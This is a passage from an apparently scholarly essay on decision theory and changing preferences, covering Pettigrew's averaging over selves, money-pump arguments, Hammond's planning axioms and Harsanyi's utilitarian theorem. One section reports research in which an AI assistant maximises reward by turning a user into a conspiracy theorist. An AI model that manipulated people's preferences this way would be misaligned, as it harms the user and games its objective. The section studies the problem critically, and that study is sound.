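The average also handles a case in which later approval is a bad guide. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. She would love whichever child she had and prefer it to any other. Suppose she now gives conceiving at once a utility of 2 and waiting a utility of 10, and would later give 12 to whichever option she had chosen. Her later utilities are the same for both options, but with weights of 0.6 on her present utilities and 0.4 on her later ones, the averages are 6 for conceiving now and 10.8 for waiting, so she should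 wait.

### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

These averages make sense only if the selves' utilities are on the same scale, but a utility function's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Adding 10 to both of the parent's numbers gives 12 for childlessness and 22 for parenthood, which represent the same preferences. Averaging over both possible selves now gives 10.8 for childlessness and 11.2 for parenthood, so parenthood is still ahead by 0.4. Under Pettigrew's rule, however, childlessness stays at 10 while parenthood rises from 7.2 to 11.2, so parenthood now ranks higher. His rule requires a common zero point as well as a common unit because the parent's utilities enter only one of the two averages.

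One could assign 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. But if a person then imagined some new horror, the utility of everything else, including lemon ice cream, would rise without her liking any of it more. One could also look for something whose value to her hasn't changed, such as chocolate ice cream, but utilities belong to whole ways her life might go, and every one of those includes either being a parent or not being one.

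Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in utility. Suppose that before she had a child, the woman gave a utility of 10 to a childless life at home, 2 to a childless life abroad, far from her friends, and 4 to parenthood. If, as a parent, she judges that her utility for parenthood has risen by the old difference between those two childless lives, it has gone from 4 to 12. If she judges that her utility for childlessness has fallen by the same amount, it has gone from 10 to 2. Two such judgments fix the unit and the zero point.

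A parent might be able to make these judgments from memory, but the woman has to decide before she is one, and Paul argues that she can't imagine a parent's point of view well enough. In Pettigrew's theory, she can assign probabilities to her future utilities, as she would to the weather. If there is a 70 per cent chance that her values would change as described and a 30 per cent chance that they would stay the same, parenthood has an expected utility of 0.7 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.24. She could base those probabilities on what other parents report. Paul has objected that someone who makes an intimate decision from other people's reports isn't choosing authentically. That may be a loss, but ignoring the best available evidence would not make her choice more rational.

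### Setting the weights

Averaging can still favor giving up one's values. Pettigrew considers someone who can either work to make an oppressive society a little better or teach herself to like it as it is. Suppose she has three selves with equal weights, and all three would give the improved society 6. Without reform, the first two would give the society 2, but the third, having learned to like it, would give it 18. The average is 6 for reform and 7.3 for learning to like the society as it is. Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and monstrous in others.

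He therefore suggests giving a self less weight the more its relevant values differ from the present self's. Drawing on Parfit's idea that what matters in survival is psychological connection, he also suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and beliefs. A future self with extreme values then has higher utilities but a lower weight.

Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this leaves the theory with little practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself. But Burri points out that the part of the theory about rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, so it doesn't support this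 verdict over the opposite one.

The further suggestions about closeness do support it, but they have an awkward consequence. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits. It seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory allows that too, but only because it allows almost any weights. Open for Debate similarly concedes that a person's duties to her other selves don't determine how much weight each is owed. Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. The theory can therefore show the prospective parent that her answer depends on whether a weight is above or below 0.75, but it leaves her to settle most of that question herself.

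### The claims of past selves

Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician, but she no longer cares about music and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, a band invites her to join and a university offers her a place. Most people would say her old ambition should not affect her choice now, and the philosopher R. M. Hare made the same point with the example of a man who had wanted to be a train driver as a boy. Yet if all her past, present and future selves had equal weight, an old ambition that lasted long enough could outweigh her present one.

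Pettigrew gives past selves some weight when the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. Blandine may owe her younger self something if that self gave up evenings and holidays to pay for the education that now lets her choose. A man who only dreamed of driving trains as a boy owes his younger self nothing, because the boy made no sacrifice.

Many people think they should keep promises to the dead, even though the dead can't enjoy anything. So the fact that a past self can no longer enjoy anything may not mean that there is nobody to repay. By the time the nobleman inherits the estate, the young socialist he used to be is also a past self. Anyone who thinks that his wife should refuse to cancel the document probably gives the young socialist's wishes some standing, although her promise to him is a separate reason to refuse.

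### How averaging brings inconsistency back

If each self gives its own utilities more weight, the weighted average changes as one self succeeds another. Suppose the young nobleman assigns a utility of 10 to giving the land away and 0 to keeping it, and will reverse these in middle age. Each self gives its own utilities a weight of 0.6 and the other's a weight of 0.4. When he is young, the averages are 6 for giving the land away and 4 for keeping it, but in middle age they are 4 and 6. Even if he always chooses the option with the higher average, he may still need his wife to hold him to the plan he made when young.

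Fixed weights don't prevent reversals either, if the evaluations that go into the average discount the future at different rates. Suppose a woman evaluates rewards in two ways at once, one with a discount factor of 0.5 per period and the other with 0.9, and gives them equal weight. She can have 10 now or 13 next period. The average weight on next period is 0.7, so the 13 is worth 9.1 to her, and she takes the 10. If the rewards are ten and eleven periods away, the 10 is worth

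10 × (0.5^10 + 0.9^10)/2 ≈ 1.75,

and the 13 is worth

13 × (0.5^11 + 0.9^11)/2 ≈ 2.04.

So she plans to wait for the 13, but takes the 10 when the time comes. Neither evaluation reverses by itself, since the impatient one always ranks the 10 higher and the patient one always ranks the 13 higher. But the impatient evaluation puts almost no value on anything ten periods away, so the patient one determines distant choices, and the impatient one gains influence as the rewards approach. Present bias can therefore arise from mixing two consistent attitudes to time.

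The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that this problem is general. Suppose the members of a group share a single stream of consumption and discount it exponentially, but not all at the same rate. Any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences then either is time inconsistent or follows one member's preferences.

Millner's work on time invariance implies that the group can avoid this problem if it need not judge by the same formula at every date. In period ten, the woman could weight her two evaluations in the ratio 0.5^10 to 0.9^10, or about 1 to 357. The 13 is then worth about 11.7 to her, and she waits as planned. But she keeps to her plan only by giving the impatient evaluation almost no weight from then on.

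*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a related result for choices under uncertainty. If separate evaluations may have different discount factors, no method of combining them can always produce a ranking that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, is time consistent, is indifferent between two options whenever every evaluation is, and gives every evaluation some influence. Roughly, if two options are equally good by the first evaluation, only the second can affect how they are ranked, so the combined ranking must discount at the second evaluation's rate. By the same argument, it must also discount at the first one's rate, which is impossible when the rates differ.

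Pitis illustrates the problem with a procrastinator. Each day of play is worth 0.5 to her, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, and playing for two days and then working is worth 3.18. So she plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the values are the same, so she plays again, and she ends up playing every day, which was worth only 1.00 to her at the start. Pitis shows that she can avoid this if the value of an action may depend on what she did earlier, so that a second day of play is worth less than the first. In effect, this treats the second day of play as a different option.

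An average can also depend on how finely someone describes the options, as Matthias Hild showed in 2001. In Pettigrew's version, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura would give the biography 3 and the drama −5, Noni would give the biography −5 and the drama 3, and each is 75 per cent sure that the film is the kind she likes. Going therefore has an expected utility of 1 for each of them, so the average is 1 and they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, and they should stay at home whichever film it is.

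Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen in his theory when later selves have learned something new and value the outcomes differently. He avoids this by describing the options so finely that no further detail would matter to any of the selves. This removes the ambiguity, but the woman then needs a description that includes everything she might come to care about.

### When someone else can change a person's preferences

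Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a version of the problem in which an AI assistant acts for a person and can change what she wants. In their model, each moment has a state of the world and a cognitive state, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The assistant's actions can alter both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score differently depending on which function the assistant uses. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

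In their main example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob would give being shown them a reward of −100. Once converted, he would give it 100 each time. If the assistant judges each moment by the preferences Bob has then, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him. Pettigrew rejected this rule because it makes abandoning one's values too easy, but here the assistant would be making that choice for Bob.

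Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him in this case. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would do best by that standard if it kept him one. Likewise, a therapy chatbot that served a user's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have questioned.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing the assistant's goal, and find that each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. The standards conflict because they give authority to preferences held at different times. An assistant that follows later preferences has a reason to make them easy to satisfy, while one that follows earlier preferences has a reason to prevent even changes for the better. Requiring approval under both sets of preferences can rule out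 almost everything the assistant could do.

Including Bob's cognitive state in the description of the world doesn't remove the conflict, because one still has to decide which reward function should count. One also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, someone might dread exercise and later be grateful to the friend who talked her into it. To tell her case from Bob's, one needs to know how the change came about and whether the new preferences are worth having. People often help each other acceptably without a general theory of which changes are legitimate, which gives Carroll and colleagues some hope that assistants could do so too.

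## The argument that preferences ought to be consistent

People whose preferences change or conflict can find decisions hard, but that doesn't make them irrational. The money pump, the best-known argument that they are, works best against someone who at a single moment prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It works much less well against someone whose preferences on one day conflict with those on the next.

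### Three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example, from 1955. A woman has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead make her an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate, and the associate to the assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank.

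Suppose the dean charges $1 for each change of contract. The professor pays to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, pays again to swap that for the associate one, and pays a third time to get the full professorship back. She now has her original contract and $3 less, and the dean can repeat the same three trades.

This works only if she treats each offer as the last. If she knows about all three in advance, she can work backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and $3 less. She would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $1. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying $1 for a contract she prefers to her old one.

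In Gustafsson's stronger version, the dean starts by offering to leave her contract alone for $1. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship at no charge, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant professorship. She knows she would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate one. At the start, then, she is choosing between a full professorship with $1 less and an associate professorship, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept her contract for nothing by refusing every offer. In a longer version, she loses more than $1 million, as long as small changes in her wealth don't change her circular preferences.

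### The premises and the objections to them

Gustafsson's argument has six main premises.

| Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| If she prefers one thing to another, she would pay some small price to get it. | She may care only about things that come in whole units, so that no price is small enough. |
| She predicts her later choices and takes them into account. | She may have no reason to trust herself after making an irrational choice. |
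| Only the options still ahead of her affect what she should choose. | A plan she made earlier may give her a reason to keep to it. |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free. | If her preferences are circular, every contract is worse than some other, so any result looks like a loss. |
| Someone could really make this series of offers. | Some preferences depend on the alternatives in a way that no series of offers can reproduce. |
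| Preferences that would force her to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in all situations. | She will probably never meet such a dean. |

Most of the objections have good answers. If she cares only about whole units, the dean can charge her a small chance of losing one. She needs little trust in herself, because paying the dollar ends the matter before she has made any irrational choice. Her loss is also of a special kind, because the full professorship is better than the same post with $1 less and better than everything that the poorer version is better than. Such a dean is unlikely, but Gustafsson holds that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she meets.

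The objection about impossible offers applies to people like Maurice, whose choice between staying at home, visiting Rome and mountaineering depends on what else he could do. Gustafsson replies, much as Broome did, that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice but not merely about which other options he has. Someone could offer him a choice between mountaineering and a weekend at home that isn't cowardly.

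The premise that only the remaining options matter is the most contested, because resolute choosers reject it. A resolute professor plans to refuse every offer, and then does so. Gustafsson objects that if she still prefers the assistant professorship when the dean offers it, she is acting against her all-things-considered preference. If making the plan changed her preference, she avoided the loss only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. She could instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational once her reasons for the plan have lapsed. This is his least convincing reply, because many people value being able to rely on their own decisions. He also acknowledges that he is restricting what people may prefer, which a purely formal theory wouldn't do.

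### Gaps in a ranking and tiny risks

Money-pump arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms need further premises. Jane doesn't rank singing against being an astronaut, with or without a $100 bonus for singing. If she has an offer to sing with the bonus, she could swap it for a place as an astronaut, and then swap that for a job singing without the bonus. She has no preference against either swap, but together they cost her $100.

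Jane doesn't have to make these swaps, so nobody can rely on getting her money. Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which she has to pay. He assumes, among other things, that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. But Jane can avoid paying if she follows a modest rule of keeping to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if she were rationally required to follow this rule, but he doesn't think she is, since neither option at the last choice is worse than the other. Still, Jane's rule is easier to defend than the professor's resolution, because she never has to act against a preference to follow it.

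Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. She would pay some fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however small, so someone could take her money and give her almost nothing in return. Gustafsson finds this irrational too, though perhaps less plainly so than paying for nothing at all.

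### Paying on Monday and again on Tuesday

In Gustafsson's cases, the person's preferences stay the same throughout. Suppose instead that a woman has a ticket for a concert on Saturday. On Monday she would rather see a play, so she pays $1 to swap tickets. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new, she prefers the concert again and pays $1 to swap back. Like the professor, she ends up with what she started with and less money, in her case $2 less, but her preferences were not circular on either day.

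The second swap was a mistake by her Monday preferences, and the first was a mistake by her Tuesday preferences. Together the swaps were a waste by either standard, because on both days she would rather have the concert ticket and her $2 than the ticket alone. But there was no day on which she wanted to make both. She is like a couple who share a ticket, where one pays to change it and the other pays to change it back. They have wasted $2, though neither was necessarily irrational.

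An ordinary change of mind can cost just as much. If the woman with the tickets had read a bad review of the play on Monday night, paying to swap back would have been sensible. Even if she had simply lost interest in the play, few people would call her irrational. Paying twice to end up where one started is not always a loss either. A commuter who pays $1 for the bus into town and $1 for the bus home has had a day in town, whereas the woman got nothing between her two payments. Her behaviour looks worse if she does this every week, because she can then predict the waste, which adds up to $104 a year.

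If she knows on Monday that she will swap back on Tuesday, she won't pay for the first swap. But foresight can also cost her money. Suppose she already has the theatre ticket on Monday, and knows that on Tuesday a dealer will offer to swap it for the concert ticket if she pays $1. He will promise not to make that offer if she pays him $1 today. She pays him, although she could have kept the theatre ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. The professor lost her dollar in the same way, but Strotz also did something similar when he gave up interest to have his salary spread over the year. Paying to bind oneself is often a sensible response to a preference one expects to change. Calling it a sign of irrationality assumes that the preference shouldn't change, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

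### Hammond's argument from planning

The economist Peter Hammond derived expected utility from principles about planning, without first assuming that people have a preference ranking. His *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) considers rules for decision trees, diagrams that branch at each choice and chance event and end in outcomes. A rule determines which options are acceptable at each choice, and there must always be at least one.

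Hammond's first premise, unrestricted domain, is that the rule covers every possible finite decision tree, however far-fetched. He thinks a complete theory should handle hypothetical problems, though one could object that nobody needs a rule for situations that will never arise.

The second, consistency, means that the rule gives the same recommendation at a given choice whether a person treats it as part of the original tree or as the start of a new one. Hammond considers this almost a tautology. When the person reaches the choice, only the rest of the tree is left, so an earlier recommendation is irrelevant unless keeping a resolution is itself part of the outcome.

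He calls the third premise consequentialism, using the term more narrowly than the moral theory does. If two trees make the same outcomes available with the same probabilities, the rule must lead to the same outcomes in both, even if the trees have different shapes.

These three premises rule out the professor's circular preferences. Suppose she can have any of the three contracts, but must first decide whether to take the full professorship or go on to choose between the other two. If she went on, she would choose the associate post over the assistant one, so she never becomes an assistant professor. If she must decide about the associate post first, she would later choose the assistant post over the full one, so she never becomes a full professor. If she must decide about the assistant post first, she would later choose the full post over the associate one, so she never becomes an associate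 professor. All three trees offer the same contracts, so the rule has to lead to the same contract in each, but every contract is ruled out in one of the trees.

The same premises imply independence. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because in the second case she might get nothing either way. Now suppose she has a two-thirds chance of getting to choose between the certain million and the even gamble, and otherwise gets nothing. Before she knows whether she will get to choose, she prefers planning to gamble, which gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, to planning to take the million, which gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But if she gets to choose, she will prefer the million, and by consistency she takes it. By consequentialism, she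 must then also pick the two-in-three chance of $1 million when offered the two lotteries directly, but she doesn't. Gustafsson turns this case into a money pump by having her pay in advance to prevent the later choice.

Hammond's fourth premise, continuity, is that an option that stays acceptable as the probabilities approach a limit is also acceptable at the limit. This excludes people who compare options by the probability of one outcome and consider the probability of another only to break ties. Anyone whose decision rule meets all four premises maximises expected utility.

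A resolute chooser rejects consistency. She gambles because she planned to, although she would take the million if she came to that choice without a plan. She can still accept consequentialism for the plans she makes at the start. McClennen observed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that Hammond's principle implies that the tree's shape is irrelevant to that first choice. A sophisticated chooser accepts consistency but rejects consequentialism, because what she ends up with depends on the shape of the tree. She expects to take the million if she reaches the choice between it and the gamble, but picks the chance of $3 million when offered the lotteries directly.

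Either of them could try to satisfy Hammond by counting resolutions or the timing of a choice as part of the outcome. Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if anything may count as part of an outcome, and that it has meaning only once someone specifies the possible outcomes. Redescribing outcomes raised the same problem for circular preferences.

The woman with the tickets violates consequentialism too. She picks the play if she chooses on Monday and the concert if she chooses on Tuesday, although the same two evenings are available both times. So Hammond's argument counts against preferences that change with time, but only because Hammond assumes that the time of choosing makes no difference.

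A later version, Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), starts from the idea that people should avoid results they can predict regretting. In an example borrowed from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio that brings the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small until he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond contrasts his approach with that of the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational only if the person would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. Gilboa thinks people may differ in how much they value transitivity, just as they do with wealth. By his test, the professor is irrational if the circle embarrasses her, but not if she is happy with it. Neither approach settles the case of the tickets, because on each day the woman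 regrets the other day's swap.

### Whether reason binds a person across time

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a reason has force at all times, not only when it applies. If a woman will need Italian in Rome in six weeks, she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she feels like it. The economist William Stanley Jevons had a similar ideal for feelings. He thought future pleasures and pains should affect us as strongly as present ones, apart from their uncertainty, but that no human mind works this way (Ostapiuk, 2019, *Human Now versus Human over Time*). Equal concern for all times clearly counts against present bias, but it helps less with the tickets, because caring equally about Monday's wish and Tuesday's doesn't determine which one to satisfy.

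In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defended the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves her present aims, against the view that she should always do what is best for herself over her whole life. Defenders of that view ask why she should sacrifice her own aims for another person's. Parfit replied that she can equally ask why she should sacrifice her present aims for ones she will have later. On his theory, the woman may be right to make each swap on the day she makes it. But Parfit didn't think all present aims were rational. He imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this attitude was irrational, even if it never changed.

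Brian Hedden argued in *Reasons without Persons* (2015) that all requirements of rationality apply at a single moment. If a machine destroyed a traveller's body and built an exact copy elsewhere, philosophers would disagree about whether she had survived, but nobody would have to settle that to work out what the copy should believe or prefer. Hedden concluded that rationality doesn't depend on which past and future people count as oneself. On his view, the woman's two swaps are no more irrational than the couple's.

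Gustafsson also doubts that a series of choices can be irrational when no single choice in it is. He argues that a rule against such a series couldn't guide anyone, because people always choose at one moment. However, some faults do seem to lie in a sequence. If a teacher passes an essay on Monday and fails the same essay on Tuesday, something has gone wrong, even if either mark would have been defensible alone. The example is convincing because the teacher owes her students equal treatment. It's less clear that a person owes equal treatment to her own earlier tastes.

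Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that consistency is required only of people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. She thinks the money pump argument fails if success is judged by a person's preferences among complete outcomes, and that a better standard is the more basic desires behind those preferences. The professor in the money pump wants money and prestige, and paying the dean to end up where she began usually frustrates such desires.

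But she can avoid the loss and keep her circular preferences, either by refusing one crucial offer she would prefer to accept or by changing her preferences briefly. Thoma argues that basic desires often permit this, because they may not determine a single ranking. But these solutions make a person's choices less stable, so someone who wants stability has a reason to give up the circular preferences instead. Thoma reaches the same conclusion about independence. Her view explains why consistency matters more to someone building a career or raising a child than to someone choosing what to do on Saturday. It also implies that a person who doesn't mind being changeable hasn't made a mistake.

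### The case against expected utility as a requirement

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rational agents, whether people or machines, need not comply with expected utility theory. They object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values can't be compared, and that the theory doesn't indicate which preferences are acceptable.

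Defenders of the axioms can answer part of the objection about comparison. Gustafsson points out that a person's preferences are complete if she would arrive at a ranking whenever she compared two options. She doesn't need to store a ranking of all possible options in her head, just as a calculator doesn't need to store every sum it can work out. This makes completeness less demanding, but it doesn't help with someone who compares two careers carefully and still can't rank them. Gustafsson's only argument against such a person is the longer money pump, which she can escape by keeping to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the stronger case on this point.

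Their other objection is less damaging. Contradicting oneself is a mistake even though logic doesn't tell people which premises to believe. A defender can likewise say that the axioms are a minimum requirement, and that other principles rule out cruel or pointless preferences. But Gustafsson can't leave the content of preferences entirely to other principles. His replies to Maurice and to the resolute professor both depend on claims about what a person may reasonably care about, so his defence of the axioms is only as strong as those claims.

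### One moment and a whole life

The money pump is a good argument against circular preferences at a single moment, although a resolute person can still resist it. The argument for completeness is weaker. Someone can satisfy every axiom and still have a different utility function each day, as the woman with the piano may.

Extending the requirement of consistency to a lifetime takes a principle that favours some of a person's successive preferences over others, or that forbids her preferences from changing. Nagel's equal concern gives no reason to favour one preference over another, and Hammond assumes that the time of choosing doesn't matter. The desire for stability that Thoma describes could support such a principle, but only for people who have it.

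The woman with the tickets still has a good reason to stop wasting money, since by both days' preferences she would be better off making neither swap. But she doesn't need the same preference on both days to stop. She could decide to exchange a ticket only after she has wanted to for a week. That would save her $104 a year, even if her preference kept changing every Tuesday.

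## Whether utilitarianism imposes a consistency that preferences lack

A utilitarian with a spare concert ticket would like to give it to whoever would benefit most. If benefit means getting what one wants, he has to know how much each person wants to hear the concert, and that can change between Monday and Tuesday. Critics charge that utilitarians avoid this difficulty by assuming a consistency that people don't have. The charge applies most directly to preference utilitarianism and to the best-known argument for it, a theorem by John Harsanyi.

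### Harsanyi's theorem

Mill, Sidgwick and R. M. Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding up of welfare for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to derive the sum from three premises that don't mention adding. He considered a judge who ranks outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, from a moral point of view.

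- Each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The judge's ranking satisfies them too.
- The judge respects the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the judge ranks them equal. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the judge ranks the first higher.

Harsanyi proved that such a judge must rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

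The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example that shows why. Suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 20 and Ben 0, a second gives Ann 0 and Ben 20, and a third gives each of them 10. A coin toss between the two unequal outcomes has an expected utility of 10 for each person. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and the equal outcome, so the judge must be indifferent too. But the judge also scores the toss by averaging the scores of its two possible results. The equal outcome must therefore score exactly halfway between the unequal ones. The same reasoning covers other odds and other outcomes, so the judge's score has to rise at a constant rate with each person's utility. Apart from a constant, it must be

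*a* × Ann's utility + *b* × Ben's utility.

If the judge considers the two unequal outcomes equally good, *a* and *b* are equal and all three outcomes tie. A judge who wanted to favour the worse off might instead add the square roots of the utilities, giving the equal outcome 6.3 and each of the others 4.5. But that judge would rank the equal outcome above the toss, although neither Ann nor Ben prefers it to the toss.

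The theorem does not imply equal weights, because each person's utility scale is arbitrary. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi added a requirement to treat everyone equally. He explained that people compare utilities by imagining that they have another person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances, and assuming that their reactions would then be much like hers. Harsanyi admitted that no observation could verify this assumption, but argued that we also rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

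The premises about individuals and the judge both concern a single time. Suppose that the woman with the piano has a flatmate who would rather not hear her practise, and that all the utilities below are on a common scale.

| | Practising | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Her utility at breakfast | 10 | 4 |
| Her utility at nine | 4 | 10 |
| Her flatmate's utility | 3 | 5 |
| Sum at breakfast | 13 | 9 |
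| Sum at nine | 7 | 15 |

All the theorem's premises can hold at breakfast and again at nine. If they do, the judge should favour practising that evening when judging at breakfast, but television when judging at nine, even though nobody has learned anything in between. To reach a single verdict, the judge needs one utility function for the woman, and the theorem does not determine which of the two to use.

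*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) adapts a related utilitarian theorem to preferences that change. In its model, a planner adds up people's utilities in each period, then adds up the periods, discounting later ones. Suppose Ann and Ben each give option X a utility of 5 today and option Y a utility of 4. Choosing X would leave them with tastes and options that give each a utility of 2 tomorrow, while choosing Y would lead to 10 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, X totals 10 + 3.6 = 13.6 and Y totals 8 + 18 = 26, so the planner chooses Y even though both prefer X today. Kulkarni and Neth keep the Pareto condition for scoring a single period, but conclude that it loses its justification as a rule about what to choose. Their planner is consistent over time, but it can also raise the total by giving people tastes that are easier to satisfy, like the assistant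 that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### The charge and its premises

The charge of imposed consistency can be set out as an argument.

1. Preference utilitarianism needs one ranking of outcomes from each person.
2. People don't have one ranking that holds at all times and in all circumstances.
3. So a preference utilitarian must choose one of a person's rankings or construct a new one.
4. The person's own preferences don't determine which ranking to use.

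If all this is right, preference utilitarians judge what is good for people partly by something other than their preferences. That would be a problem for Harsanyi in particular, who defended a principle of preference autonomy, according to which a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for her.

Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism needs a ranking from each person, but some versions need less. A utilitarian has to know how well each person fares in each outcome, and could work this out by adding up her satisfied desires, each weighted by its strength. Heathwood defends a theory of this kind in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006). If the woman wants to practise in the morning and wants to watch television in the evening, both desires can enter the sum, and nobody has to combine them into a ranking. But someone still has to decide which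 desires count and how to compare their strength at different times.

People do lack a single ranking, though critics can exaggerate this. In the Dutch budget experiment, one utility function approximated most people's choices fairly well, and some apparent conflicts are only mistakes. Harsanyi, like preference purifiers, allowed for mistakes. He distinguished the manifest preferences a person's behaviour shows from the true preferences she would have with full information, careful reasoning and a clear head. This distinction works well for someone who loses $10 because she failed to add up two gambles, but less well for the woman and her piano, since she may be clear-headed both at breakfast and at nine o'clock.

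Full information would not stop people's values from changing either. Heathwood sees nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing what she wants for its own sake. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, grants that information can settle some cases. A bachelor may want to marry on the condition that he would still want to be married afterwards, and lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't. But another bachelor may want to marry because he believes marriage is sacred, whether or not he will believe it later. Learning that he will become indifferent gives him no reason to give up the wish.

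Harsanyi inferred the strength of people's preferences from their choices among lotteries. John Rawls objected that utilities derived this way only reflect attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that they reveal how much people care about things. Someone who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 must care roughly a thousand times as much about winning as about losing the $5, perhaps because she badly needs a car. This is a reasonable answer as long as her choices among lotteries are stable. But the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found suggest that the measured strength of a preference can depend on how people are asked.

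The rest of the argument depends on whether a person's preferences can themselves determine which of her preferences should count.

### Brandt's examples

Richard Brandt defended a desire theory of welfare in 1979 but, as Heathwood reports, concluded by 1982 that no version of it could handle changing desires. In one of Brandt's examples, a convinced sceptic has wanted for most of his life that no priest be called when he is dying, but on his deathbed he weakens and asks for one. In another, a six-year-old boy wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Suppose that when the day comes, he would rather stay at home.

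One could weight every desire by its strength and how long it lasts. Suppose the sceptic opposed the priest for forty years with a strength of 2, and wants him for one day with a strength of 10. Multiplying strength by years, the old desire scores 80 and the new one about 0.03, so refusing the dying man the priest would be better for him. Likewise, if the boy kept his wish to ride the roller coaster until he was 49, it could outweigh his reluctance on the day, and his family would then benefit him by putting him on the ride.

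Most people would ignore the boy's wish, which suggests that past desires don't count. But many hesitate about the sceptic, because his earlier wish expressed a conviction he had lived by. Counting only the desires a person has at the moment of decision doesn't work either. In Heathwood's example, someone wants to play pushpin, a children's game, but after another day he will want poetry instead for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently in place of poetry would not be a kindness.

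### Four attempts to choose among a person's preferences

In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Hare did not settle how to balance present desires against future ones. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he drew a distinction that helps with Brandt's cases. A now-for-then preference is one a person has now about what should happen later, and a then-for-then preference is one she will have later about what happens at that time. Hare set now-for-then preferences aside and held that a prudent person gives full weight now to her then-for-then preferences. The boy's wish was only ever a now-for-then preference, so it doesn't count. The sceptic's lifelong opposition to the priest doesn't count either, but his deathbed request does.

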